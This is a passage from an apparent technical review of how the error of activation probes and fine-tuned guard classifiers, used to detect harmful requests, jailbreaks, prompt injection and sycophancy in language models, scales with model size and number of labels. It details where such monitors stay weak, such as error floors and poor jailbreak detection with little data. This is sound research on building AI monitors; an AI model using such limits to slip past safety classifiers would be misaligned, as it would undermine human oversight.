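The square root means that a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of its distance. The exponent of one half is rounded from an estimate of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.15, based on the seven half-way points. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary in fits to other data, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families on *Truth*, and from 0.12 to 0.40 on the other five datasets with Qwen2.5. At an exponent of 0.12, doubling the model size lowers the half-way point by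 only 8%, compared with 29% at one half. They kept one half because the best single exponent for all five families was 0.47 and fitted no better. Larger models need fewer labels in all these fits, but the saving is often smaller than the square root implies.

The choice of family matters at least as much. At 8 billion parameters, the halfway point on *Truth* is about 140 labels for Qwen3.5, 440 for Gemma-4, 510 for Ministral-3, 1,000 for OLMo-3 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. The families' floors at that size follow the same order, except that the last two are swapped. When a family's activations separate true from false statements well, a probe also seems to learn the difference from fewer examples.

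Training a model to be an assistant has a similar effect and helps most when labels are scarce. Wu and Wei tested this on *Truth* with the last-token probe. On OLMo-3 7B, assistant training lowered the error from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16 at 1,000 labels, but only from 0.111 to 0.096 at a million. On Qwen2.5, the law fitted to base models overestimated the error of the assistant versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. A team monitoring an assistant will therefore probably need fewer labels than the base-model curves suggest, at least for this task and this probe.

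### Curves that fall more gradually

On some datasets, the error starts to fall early but then takes far longer to approach the floor than the label law allows. Wu and Wei describe such curves by adding an exponent g, the steepness, to the uncovered share:

uncovered share = B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g).

When g is 1, this is the original formula. The halfway point is B/√N for any g, but a smaller g stretches the curve on both sides of that point. To cover 90% of the distance, a probe needs 9 times as many labels as it needs for the first half when g = 1, and about 180 times as many when g = 0.42.

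The table shows the fitted steepness for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5. The last two columns give the typical gap between formula and data, first with g fixed at 1 and then with g fitted.

| Dataset | Kind of label | g | Gap with g = 1 | Gap with g fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy* | Constructed | 1.33 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| *Jailbreak* | Written to order | 0.94 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| *Truth* | Constructed | 0.91 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
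| *Policy violation* | Mixed | 0.73 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| *General harm* | Written to order | 0.42 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| *Prompt injection* | Written to order | 0.37 | 0.045 | 0.015 |

The extra constant makes little difference for four of the datasets. For *General harm* and *Prompt injection*, it removes about two thirds of the gap, and leaving it out leads to bad predictions. On *General harm*, the 7.62-billion-parameter model's measured error reaches 0.05 at 19,000 labels. The formula with the fitted g predicts about 16,000, while the simple formula predicts about 690, less than a twentieth of the labels needed.

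The source of the labels can't fully explain the gradual curves on these two datasets, whose requests Claude wrote to order. *Jailbreak* uses essentially the same pairs of requests but has a steepness of 0.94. Gradual curves also occur without any model-written text. Every label in *Truth* comes from a table of facts, yet the last-token probe's steepness there is 0.61 with Qwen2.5 and ranges from 0.54 to 0.79 across the five families.

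A mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce such a curve. The probe would learn the easy pairs from a few dozen examples and the hard ones only from thousands, so the average error would fall more gradually than the error on either kind. The pairs in *General harm* vary widely in how much the two requests differ. The median difference is seven words, but in 15% of pairs it is at most three. The long prompts in *Jailbreak* might make all pairs hard by hiding the easy differences. This is only a guess, and it does not explain why the surrounding text in *Prompt injection* has no such effect.

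### How many labels a target takes

Wu and Wei also read the number of labels needed for a given error directly off the measured curves, so the result doesn't depend on the formula. The first table gives their results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 at an error of 0.20.

| Model | *General harm* | *Prompt injection* | *Sycophancy* | *Truth* | *Policy violation* | *Jailbreak* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
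| 0.5B | 600 | 2,700 | 5,200 | 310,000 | 200,000 | 430,000 |
| 1.5B | 210 | 780 | 1,700 | 11,000 | 23,000 | 12,000 |
| 3B | 110 | 280 | 810 | 3,100 | 2,900 | 3,800 |
| 7B | 96 | 250 | 870 | 6,200 | 2,600 | 5,000 |
| 14B | 69 | 61 | 710 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| 32B | 34 | 32 or fewer | 520 | 4,700 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 72B | 32 or fewer | 34 | 280 | 480 | 1,100 | 540 |

The second table gives the results at an error of 0.10. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

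| Model | *General harm* | *Prompt injection* | *Sycophancy* | *Truth* | *Policy violation* | *Jailbreak* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 560,000 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | 7,100 | 270,000 | 130,000 | – | – | – |
| 3B | 1,400 | 15,000 | 2,800 | – | 410,000 | – |
| 7B | 920 | 8,200 | 3,000 | – | 220,000 | – |
| 14B | 460 | 5,300 | 2,100 | 17,000 | 150,000 | 96,000 |
| 32B | 350 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 9,900 | 110,000 | 29,000 |
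| 72B | 120 | 1,300 | 780 | 2,900 | 88,000 | 20,000 |

The number of labels needed to reach a given error varies widely between tasks. The 7B model reaches an error of 0.10 with 920 labels on *General harm* and 220,000 on *Policy violation*, but its error on *Jailbreak* is still above 0.10 with a million. Halving this model's error from 0.20 to 0.10 takes about 3 times as many labels on *Sycophancy*, 33 times as many on *Prompt injection* and 85 times as many on *Policy violation*.

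The number of labels needed rises most steeply when the target error is close to the model's floor. On *General harm*, the smallest model reaches an error of 0.20 with 600 labels and 0.15 with 3,200, but needs 560,000 for 0.10 and never reaches 0.05. The largest model reaches 0.05 with 790 labels. On *Truth*, *Policy violation* and *Jailbreak*, no Qwen2.5 model reaches 0.05. A team that slightly underestimates the floor can therefore plan a modest labelling budget for a target the model cannot reach, so targets just above the predicted floor are risky.

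The labelled examples are also not independent of one another. *Sycophancy* has 1.43 million examples, but they come from only 71,708 pairs of true and false statements, each phrased in ten ways. In *Prompt injection*, each training pair appears in six different texts on average. *Truth* has far more distinct facts, but they cover only 37 kinds of relation, such as birthplace or political party, and the test uses relations that are absent from training. Later labels may therefore add less than fresh examples would, and some of the levelling off may come from repetition in the data rather than a limit of the language model. If so, a million labels on more varied examples would give a lower error floor.

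### Why public datasets rarely show the whole curve

Fitting the label law requires measurements both before and after the halfway point. Wu and Wei trained probes on 26 public safety datasets and found that most do not provide both.

Many classification tasks are too easy to show where the fall in error reaches its half-way point. In tests on 14 tasks, most of the fall had usually happened by 32 labels, so the half-way point usually lay somewhere below that.

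Other datasets have too few labels to estimate the floor reliably. None of the 14 had enough examples for a training set above about 32,000 labels, and some curves were still falling when the labels ran out. If *Truth* had only 3,000 labels, the 7B model's error would reach 0.21 according to the label law, still more than twice its floor of 0.095. A curve with a much lower floor and a slower decline would fit the data up to 3,000 labels almost equally well.

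A classifier that only counts words does well on all 14 datasets, so a rapid drop in error may reflect how fast the probe learns telltale vocabulary. Wu and Wei excluded a 27th dataset because it used a single template and 53.6% of its labels leaked between the training and test sets.

Pairs with nearly identical wording avoid most of these problems, but they are harder than much of what a real classifier has to judge, because users' harmless requests rarely differ from harmful ones by only a few words. Estimates from such pairs of how many labels a classifier needs are therefore probably too high for blatant cases and more realistic for borderline ones.

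### More data for fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuned classifiers also improve with more data, but the evidence consists of trends and a few comparisons, with no fitted equation relating error to the number of labels. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of their constitution-based training data, in which most harmful examples were written to fit a label chosen in advance. They tested these classifiers the same way they tested models of different sizes, and classifiers trained on more data were substantially better at detecting jailbreaks.

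In a separate experiment, they varied the number of transformations, such as translation, used to make altered copies of the examples. Detection generally rose with the number of transformations. They ran this experiment with a quarter of the training text, so the gain seems to come from variety rather than volume. The experiment also shows why D is hard to define for such a pipeline, since a translated copy adds a training example but its label contains no new judgement about what is harmful.

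Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples may make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each generated attack elicits a harmful reply from a model without safety training. The label law cannot describe a classifier that gets worse with more examples, because its predicted error can only fall as D grows.

*Libra* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports numbers for a guard model for Chinese text, trained in two stages. For the first stage, a language model wrote harmful questions, several other models answered them, and two labellers judged each answer. This stage used about 240,000 examples on which the labellers agreed. The second stage used about 18,000 answers to questions from an existing collection. The two labellers had disagreed on these answers, so a stronger model, GPT-4o, labelled them. Three human annotators labelled the 5,720 test examples by majority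 vote, and a safety expert confirmed the labels.

A 14-billion-parameter guard model trained on second-stage data alone was 83.5% accurate. Accuracy rose as Chen and colleagues added first-stage data, reaching 86.5% with all 240,000 first-stage labels, or about 18% fewer errors. The added labels helped much more when second-stage data were scarce, raising accuracy from 67.5% to 82.5% with the smallest second-stage set. This fits the general shape of the label law, in which additional labels reduce error most when it is far above its floor.

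However, the average hides large differences between the three parts of the test.

| Test examples | Second stage only | Both stages | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from an existing Chinese collection | 85.02% | 85.34% | 0.32 |
| Questions written by a language model | 77.03% | 82.96% | 5.93 |
| Examples translated from English datasets | 88.47% | 91.14% | 2.67 |

Two thirds of the total gain comes from questions produced in the same way as the first-stage training data. On questions from the existing Chinese collection, the gain is about 4 of 1,262 examples, which could easily be chance. The second stage already contained other questions from that collection, so there may have been less left to learn. Still, a curve measured on model-written test questions would have made the extra 240,000 labels look far more valuable than they were on the collection's questions.

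Other choices mattered as much as the amount of data. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy from 81.8% to 86.5% by training the model to write a short explanation after each verdict. This gain was larger than the gain from all the first-stage data, and the finished guard model does not need to write the explanations when it is used.

Comparisons between separately developed guard models are harder to interpret. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRT*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, with reasoning written by another language model. They also tested another team's GuardReasoner-8B, a Llama-based guard model of the same size trained on at least 40,000 examples. The table shows the average results.

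| Test | Llama guard, 8,000 examples | GuardReasoner-8B, at least 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak (share detected) | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks (share detected) | 72.7% | 95.8% |
| Mixed harmful and harmless requests (F1) | 0.745 | 0.851 |

The pattern is consistent with more data helping mainly on difficult cases, since 8,000 examples were nearly enough for plainly harmful requests. But GuardReasoner also used different examples and added a second round of training focused on hard cases. Either could explain the gap on jailbreaks, so the comparison can't show that the number of examples caused it.

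How error falls also depends on which part of a classifier the labels train. Zhao and colleagues used 40,000 examples to replace GuardReasoner's written reasoning with a fixed sequence of 250 to 290 learned vectors, which makes the guard model much faster. The guard model was already trained and did not change. Plotting error against the number of these examples would therefore show how much data the replacement needs, which may be far less than a new guard model needs to learn what is harmful.

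## How is a fitted curve tested before it is trusted?

Wu and Wei fitted the size law and the label law to errors they had already measured, but a team planning a probe for a new model wants to predict an error that nobody has measured. To test whether a formula can do this, researchers fit it to some of the measurements and compare its predictions with the rest.

### A close fit is weak evidence

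On *Truth*, the size law accounts for 94% of the variation in log error across the seven Qwen2.5 models. This does not establish that error follows a power law, because errors that fall steadily with size lie close to many different falling curves. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that a power law can account for much of the variance even in data that do not follow one. That paper is about power laws that describe how common large and small values are, but the same problem arises here.

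The next table compares the size law for *Truth* with an invented formula whose error never drops below 0.05.

| Parameters (billions) | Size law: 0.147 × N^(−0.216) | Invented: 0.05 + 0.095 × N^(−0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 1.54 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| 3.09 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 72.7 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.059 |

The two formulas differ by at most 0.002 on the three smallest models, but at a trillion parameters the invented formula predicts nearly twice the error that the size law does. A team that had probed only those three models would need measurements on larger ones to tell which formula was right.

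### Predicting the next size

In their main test, Wu and Wei fit the size law separately for each combination of probe type, dataset and model family, using at least the three smallest models. They then compare the error it predicts for the next larger model, at the largest number of labels, with the measured error. For each probe type and dataset, the seven Qwen2.5 sizes allow four predictions, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, with four sizes each, allow one each. Two probe types and six datasets give 72 predictions in total, 48 of them on Qwen2.5.

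A fitted curve has to predict the next model's error better than simpler rules do, because neighbouring models often have similar errors and almost any sensible guess will come close. The simplest rule, persistence, predicts that the next model will have the same error as the largest one measured so far. Another plots error against the logarithm of model size and extends a straight line through the two largest models. A third fits the line to all the models measured.

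Suppose that models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters have errors of 0.200, 0.160 and 0.128. The rules then predict the following.

| Rule | Error at 8 billion | Error at 64 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.102 | 0.052 |
| Line through the two largest models | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Line through all three models | 0.091 | below zero |
| Persistence | 0.128 | 0.128 |

If the measured error at 8 billion parameters were 0.11, all four predictions would be within 0.02 of it. At 64 billion, the predictions differ greatly, and the straight lines give error values that are impossible or implausibly low. The most important comparison is with persistence, which assumes that error stays at its last measured value, because a law that can't beat persistence adds nothing to that measurement.

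The next table gives the real results for the 72 predictions. The last column uses relative error, which is the size of the difference between the predicted and measured error, divided by the measured error.

| Rule | Within 0.02 of the measured error | Within 25% of the measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Size law | 72% | 72% |
| Line through the two largest models | 54% | 43% |
| Line through all models in the fit | 46% | 18% |
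| Persistence | – | 49% |

The size law also came within 0.05 in 97% of cases. But an absolute tolerance of 0.02 is loose for accurate probes, and 53 of the 72 measured errors were 0.1 or less. If the measured error is 0.05, every prediction from 0.03 to 0.07 passes, although the highest is more than twice the lowest. On *Truth*, the fitted line falls by only 0.011 between the two largest Qwen2.5 models, so a prediction of no change would probably pass too. Even the invented formula above would pass for the largest model, since it gives 0.072 and the measured error is 0.056.

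Relative error is a stricter test for these probes, and the law still does clearly better than persistence. The law's median relative error is 19% and persistence's is 26%, and the law was closer to the measurement in 49 of the 72 cases. But the 25% limit is just below persistence's median error, so a slightly looser limit would have accepted more of persistence's predictions.

The 72 predictions are not independent, because the four fits for Qwen2.5 use overlapping sets of models and all six datasets use the same models. Wu and Wei therefore resampled the 36 combinations of probe, dataset and family instead of the individual predictions. This gave a 95% interval of 8 to 39 points for the law's lead over persistence in the relative test. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because *Truth* and *Sycophancy* share their facts and three other datasets share the pairs Claude wrote.

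Predictions seem to get more accurate when the fit includes more model sizes. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions came within 0.02 with three sizes and 10 of 12 with six, but that difference could easily be chance. The six-size fits are also tested on the largest model, which tends to have the lowest error, so the fixed tolerance is loosest there relative to the error.

### Longer jumps

Predicting several model sizes ahead is harder, both with the size law and with the alternatives. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict results for the four larger ones, in 11 combinations of probe and dataset.

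| Model predicted | Size law within 0.02 | Persistence within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

For the next size up, the law does no better than persistence on this measure. It does better when the target is at least about five times as large as the biggest model in the fit, which is also where a prediction saves the most work. For the two largest models together, the law beats persistence by 45 points, but with only 11 combinations the 95% interval runs from 9 to 77.

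Most of this success comes from using logarithmic axes. A power law drawn through only the 1.5B and 3B models came within 0.02 for 59% of the predictions for the two largest models, compared with 68% for the power law fitted to all three small models. A straight line fitted to the errors rather than their logarithms came that close for only 14%. The results are good evidence that error falls by a roughly constant share with each doubling of model size, but weaker evidence that the exact fitting procedure matters.

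### Predicting whole learning curves

The results so far are for the error at the largest number of labels, where the curves have mostly levelled off. Predictions of the whole curve, from 32 labels upwards, are much less accurate. Only 47% of 702 such predictions for the next size came within 0.02, and the median miss was 0.021. When the curves of the two largest Qwen2.5 models were predicted from those of the three smallest, 39% of predictions came within 0.02, compared with 9% for persistence at the same number of labels.

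The middle of the curve is hard to predict because error falls so fast there. Suppose a probe's error falls from 0.5 to a floor of 0.1, and the team estimates a half-way point 30% higher than the true one. At the true half-way point, the predicted error is too high by 0.026, which fails the test. With a hundred times as many labels, the same mistake raises the predicted error by only about 0.001. The fitted half-way points of two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models on *Truth* can differ by more than a factor of two in the wrong direction, so misses like this are to be expected.

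Wu and Wei also tested whether the curves extend to more labels. They fitted them to results from training sets of up to 100,000 labels, then predicted the error of the same Qwen2.5 models trained on a million. For the all-layer probe, 52% of 42 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 76% of 21 predictions for the last-token probe.

The result for the all-layer probe looks poor, given that many curves barely fall over this range. Part of the reason is that the procedure fits the size law at the largest number of labels available, here 100,000, and uses that line as the floor. The predicted error can never drop below this line, however many labels the team adds. Where a curve is still falling at 100,000 labels, as on *General harm* for small models, the prediction will tend to be too high. A team with a small label budget faces the same problem because it has no measurements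 of the real floor.

### How certain are the constants?

An error in the slope α affects a prediction more the further the curve is extrapolated. The table below illustrates this with slopes that Wu and Wei fitted to runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models on *Truth*. Its last column gives the error that the lowest and highest slopes would imply for a 72-billion-parameter model, as a multiple of the error at 3 billion.

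| Sizes in the fit | Largest divided by smallest | α | Error at 72 billion relative to 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9–3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 1.29 to 0.16 |
| 3 | 4.3–6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.72 to 0.41 |
| 4 | 9.5–15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.59 to 0.46 |
| 5 | 21–30 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.58 to 0.48 |
| 6 | 47–66 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.53 to 0.52 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 0.51 |

With two sizes, the fitted law could predict anything from a 29% rise to an 84% fall. The predictions agree fairly well once the sizes span a factor of about ten. Some of this agreement is automatic, because longer runs share most of their models (the two runs of six have five in common). Still, a factor of ten is a reasonable minimum for using the slope. The constant B in the label law is steadier in relative terms, staying between 2,171 and 5,055 in all the runs and within 16% of its final value once a run had four sizes.

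The published intervals for the constants are much narrower than this. Wu and Wei estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew three results at random from the three runs of each probe, allowing repeats, then refitted the law to the new averages. Doing this 200 times gave a 90% interval of 0.205 to 0.225 for α on *Truth*.

The interval measures only how much α would change if someone retrained the same probes on the same models. It leaves out the scatter of the models around the fitted line. The ordinary standard error of the line includes that scatter and is about 0.02, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.26, four times as wide. Neither interval accounts for how α might differ in another model family, or for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

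With only three repetitions, resampling also understates the spread of their average by nearly a fifth. The three draws of a million labels from *General harm* hardly differ, since each takes more than 95% of the dataset's examples. This dataset has the tightest interval, 0.409 to 0.415, mostly because its repetitions vary so little.

### The lesson of Chinchilla

Narrow intervals have misled researchers before. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a law for the loss of language models, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They used it to decide how large a model to train for a given amount of computing power, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. Their formula was

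L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these points poorly. They also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while two other methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues suggested about 20. The refitted formula implied about 20 as well.

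One cause was that the software searching for the best constants stopped too early, because of how Hoffmann and colleagues scaled the quantity it was minimising. The other was that they rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text. With 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the part of the loss that depends on data by about 13%.

The early stopping also affected the intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues found one about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, when fewer than 500 were done. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise reading of the chart and got a width of about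 0.045. The implausibly narrow interval reappeared when each refit started from the finished solution instead of from scratch. The main conclusion, that model size and training data should grow together, held in both checks.

Only some of these problems apply to probes. The size law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so its best constants can be calculated directly, without a search that might stop too early. Rounding the constants also does little harm, because N is measured in billions and its values run from 0.5 to 72 rather than up to numbers like 100 billion. With the constants rounded to 0.15 and 0.22, the predicted error for the largest model is still 0.058. The warning about narrow intervals does apply. Wu and Wei calculated theirs correctly, but a reader who treats them as the uncertainty of a prediction will be far too confident.

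The laws also give a single number for each new model, with no range. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), this is true of most methods for extrapolating scaling laws, although such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A team can estimate a rough range from how far off past predictions were. Since 97% of the predictions for the next size came within 0.05, a predicted error of 0.08 with many labels suggests a real error between 0.03 and 0.13, which is too wide a range for many decisions.

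### Choosing between formulas

Before choosing the label law, Wu and Wei compared six standard learning-curve formulas on ten combinations of dataset and family, fitting each model's curve separately. The table shows the typical gap between each formula and the measurements for the all-layer probe.

| Formula for the share covered | Constants per model | Gap on *Truth* with Qwen2.5 | Median gap over ten combinations |
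|---|---|---|---|
| Hill: D/(D + D₀) | 1 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Hill with a steepness g | 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Weibull | 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Wu and Wei chose the Hill formula, which fit best of the four formulas with one constant in nine of the ten combinations. The exponential formula fit better on *Sycophancy*, where the error falls more abruptly. However, these are fits to known points. Wu and Wei chose the formula after seeing the results of all seven Qwen2.5 models on *Truth*, including the larger models that the hold-out test later treats as unknown. The test of whole curves is therefore not entirely blind for this dataset and family, but it is fairer for the others.

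A second comparison shows that a closer fit to the known points may hardly improve predictions for held-out models. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent of model size in the label law to the data instead of fixing it at one half, the formula matched the known points more closely in most settings. For *Policy violation*, the typical gap shrank from 0.040 to 0.030. On the held-out models, however, both versions placed 47% of the whole-curve predictions within 0.02, and the fitted exponent did better in only one of six tests, by 4 percentage points.

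Wu and Wei also fitted two formulas from research on language-model training. One has the same additive form as the Chinchilla law, with probe error in place of loss. The other, which Kaplan and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets model size and data interact. Neither has an upper limit, so with very few labels both can give errors above 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The additive form also assumes that extra labels lower a probe's error by the same amount on every model, but in the measurements, larger models approach their floors with fewer labels.

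Both formulas include an irreducible error, which Wu and Wei estimated to be near zero. They resampled the measurements to test how reliable those estimates are. In most cases, both ends of the 90% interval were exactly zero, probably because the fit does not allow negative values and repeatedly settled on zero. For *Prompt injection*, however, the interval under the second formula reaches 0.033, not far below the error of 0.041 that the size law gives for the largest Qwen2.5 model, so most of the remaining error on that dataset could be irreducible.

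Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the irreducible error is especially hard to estimate from small models. They fitted scaling laws to independent samples of training runs on language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely, so the curves diverged when extended far enough. The estimates became reliable only once a curve had begun to level off. On most probe datasets, the error shows no sign of levelling off with model size up to 72 billion parameters, so the fitted irreducible errors near zero are weak evidence about much larger models.

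A curve may also bend, so Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. With enough segments, it can fit almost any smooth curve, so they tested it on held-out points at larger scales. The formula gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while no simpler formula was best on more than 14% of either.

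Even this formula did not reliably predict a sharp bend. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included some training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the bend.

This warning applies only partly to the number of labels, because the label law already includes two bends, one where the error begins to fall steeply from the level of guessing and one where it nears its floor. But measurements taken only before the fall contain little information about when it will begin. The warning applies fully to model size. The size law has no bends, and a formula with one bend has six constants, almost as many as there are Qwen2.5 models. The existing measurements can't rule out a bend just beyond 72 billion parameters.

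### Fits at a fixed false-positive rate

Wu and Wei also refitted their laws to a measure closer to real use, the miss rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Guessing gives miss rates of 0.99 and 0.999 at these two settings, so these values replace 0.5 in the label law. They used 262 measurements of the all-layer probe from four datasets on Qwen2.5 and 200 measurements of the last-token probe on *Truth*.

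| Quantity fitted | Typical gap, all-layer probe | Typical gap, last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 0.024–0.036 | 0.015–0.027 |
| Miss rate at 1% false positives | 0.022–0.058 | 0.021–0.043 |
| Miss rate at 0.1% false positives | 0.011–0.033 | – |

The formulas fit miss rates about as closely as they fit probe error, and the fit even looks better at 0.1%. This may only be because many probes miss nearly everything at such a strict threshold. If most measured miss rates are near 0.999, a formula that starts there will easily come close to them.

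The strictest threshold also depends on very few examples. Each test set has 18,000 harmless examples, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 18 false alarms. A handful of unusual harmless examples can therefore change both the threshold and the miss rate. These curves were also fitted to known miss rates, whereas the hold-out results above are for probe error. The fits support using the same kind of curve for miss rates, but a team would still need to test its predictions at the threshold it plans to use.

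### Tuning and the choice of task

Poor tuning can hide a scaling law or distort its slope. Lourie and colleagues trained small language models and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to their settings, so careless tuning raises the error most at the small end of the curve, where teams take most of their measurements.

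Probes have fewer settings, but the choice of layer has the same effect. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on every layer of the Qwen2.5 models with 100,000 labels from *Truth*. The best layer was always 64% to 80% of the way through the model. Using the last layer raised the error by about 0.085 on the two smallest models but by 0.018 on the largest. A team that always used the last layer would have found a steeper size law and might have expected too much from larger models. Wu and Wei avoided this by choosing among several depths in each run.

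Lourie and colleagues also used three separate groups of model sizes: one to fit the law, one to check choices of method, and one for the final test. This is hard to do with probes, since few model families have more than four sizes, so readers must rely on a full account of the choices behind a fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many left out details needed to reproduce their results, and that choices made in fitting can change the law considerably.

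The most basic risk is that a new task has no regular curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested language models of different sizes. On only 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the rest, it was noisy, jumped suddenly, got worse, changed direction or showed no trend. Details of the set-up mattered too. On one set of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved steadily, while another's improved and then got worse.

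Probe error is more like these tasks than like training loss, because it measures a particular ability that developers did not train for directly. It fell with model size in all 30 combinations of dataset and family, a much higher rate than 39%. But Wu and Wei built their datasets to leave room for improvement. Error may fall less regularly on tasks that a team meets in practice. Pham and colleagues, for example, found nearly flat results on policy benchmarks.

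Too narrow a range of models can also hide a real trend. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues saw no trend among models with similar training losses, but a clear one among models with a wider range of losses. For a new harm or model family, a team therefore has to test several well-separated model sizes itself, leaving the largest out of the fit to check the curve's prediction.

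## Can the curves choose between more labels, a larger model and another kind of classifier?

A team whose probe is not accurate enough can label more examples, move to a larger language model or train a different kind of probe. Wu and Wei use the fitted laws to predict the error for each option and choose between them before anyone trains a probe on the larger model. The predictions don't have to be accurate for this, because the team only needs to know which of two options costs less.

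### A larger model or more labels

Wu and Wei first fit the size law and the label law to the smaller models, using the labels they already have. They then use the label law to calculate how many labels the largest of these models would need to reach the target error. They repeat the calculation for the next model size up, using the error floor that the size law predicts for it. Finally, they compare the cost of the two options and choose the cheaper one.

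Solving the label law for D gives

D = (B/√N) × (0.5 − target)/(target − E(N)),

where E(N) is the model's floor. The cost is N × D, the number of parameters in billions times the number of labels, which is roughly the compute needed to pass the training examples through the model once.

In the worked example, a team has probed the four smallest Qwen2.5 models on *Truth* with up to 10,000 labels each and wants an error of 0.13. According to the laws, the 7B model needs 14,900 labels and costs about 113,000 units, while the 14B model needs 7,230 labels and costs about 107,000, so the team should move to the larger model.

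The two costs differ by only about 6%, far less than the likely error in either. On its measured curve, the 7B model needs 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, so 14,900 labels would not have brought it to 0.13. The measurements favour the 14B model, as predicted, but the predictions were too close for this one correct choice to be strong evidence that the curves can choose between models.

The formula also shows when a larger model needs less compute to reach a target error. If the distance between target and floor stayed the same, moving from 7B to 14B would multiply the compute by 1.39, the square root of the ratio of the models' sizes. The larger model therefore uses less compute only if its lower floor increases that distance by more than 39%. This is likely when the target is close to the smaller model's floor and unlikely when the target is far above it. The measured curves for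 *Sycophancy* show both cases. For an error of 0.20, the 14B model needs 710 labels and the 32B model 520, so the smaller model uses less compute (10,500 units against 17,000). For an error of 0.05, they need 20,000 and 2,700 labels, and the larger model uses less than a third as much compute.

### How often the choice is right

Wu and Wei tested the method on 45 choices, with 1,000 to 31,623 labels available and target errors of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. They compared it with four other rules.

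| Rule | Right choices out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Size law and label law | 33 |
| Move to the larger model once the current curve has flattened | 26 |
| Kaplan's formula, in which model size and data interact | 20 |
| Extend the current model's own curve, and move up if it misses the target | 18 |
| Additive formula, as in the Chinchilla law | 17 |

The laws did best, but the four rules they were compared with are weaker baselines than they seem. Each of the 45 cases has one right answer out of two, so either "always add labels" or "always move up" must be right in at least 23. That is more than three of the four baselines got right, and it requires no measurements. Wu and Wei did not include either rule in the comparison.

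The 45 cases also contain fewer than 45 separate questions, because the same pair of models and the same target can appear several times with different numbers of available labels but the same right answer. Even if the cases were independent, a 95% interval for the laws' success rate would run from about 59% to 84%.

Wu and Wei left out every case in which the measured costs differed by less than a factor of two. Close cases are harder to get right, so the success rate over all choices is probably lower than 73%, although a wrong choice in a close case wastes little. They also required both models to reach the target, which excludes the most expensive mistakes, where a team keeps buying labels for a model that can never reach it.

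For six datasets, seven Qwen2.5 sizes and target errors of 0.15 and 0.10, Wu and Wei also checked whether the fitted error floor was below the target and whether the measured curve reached the target within a million labels. The two results agreed in 80 of 84 cases. But the fit included the same models, so this did not test predictions for new models.

### Adding the price of a label

The cost N × D treats labels as free. In practice, their price varies enormously:

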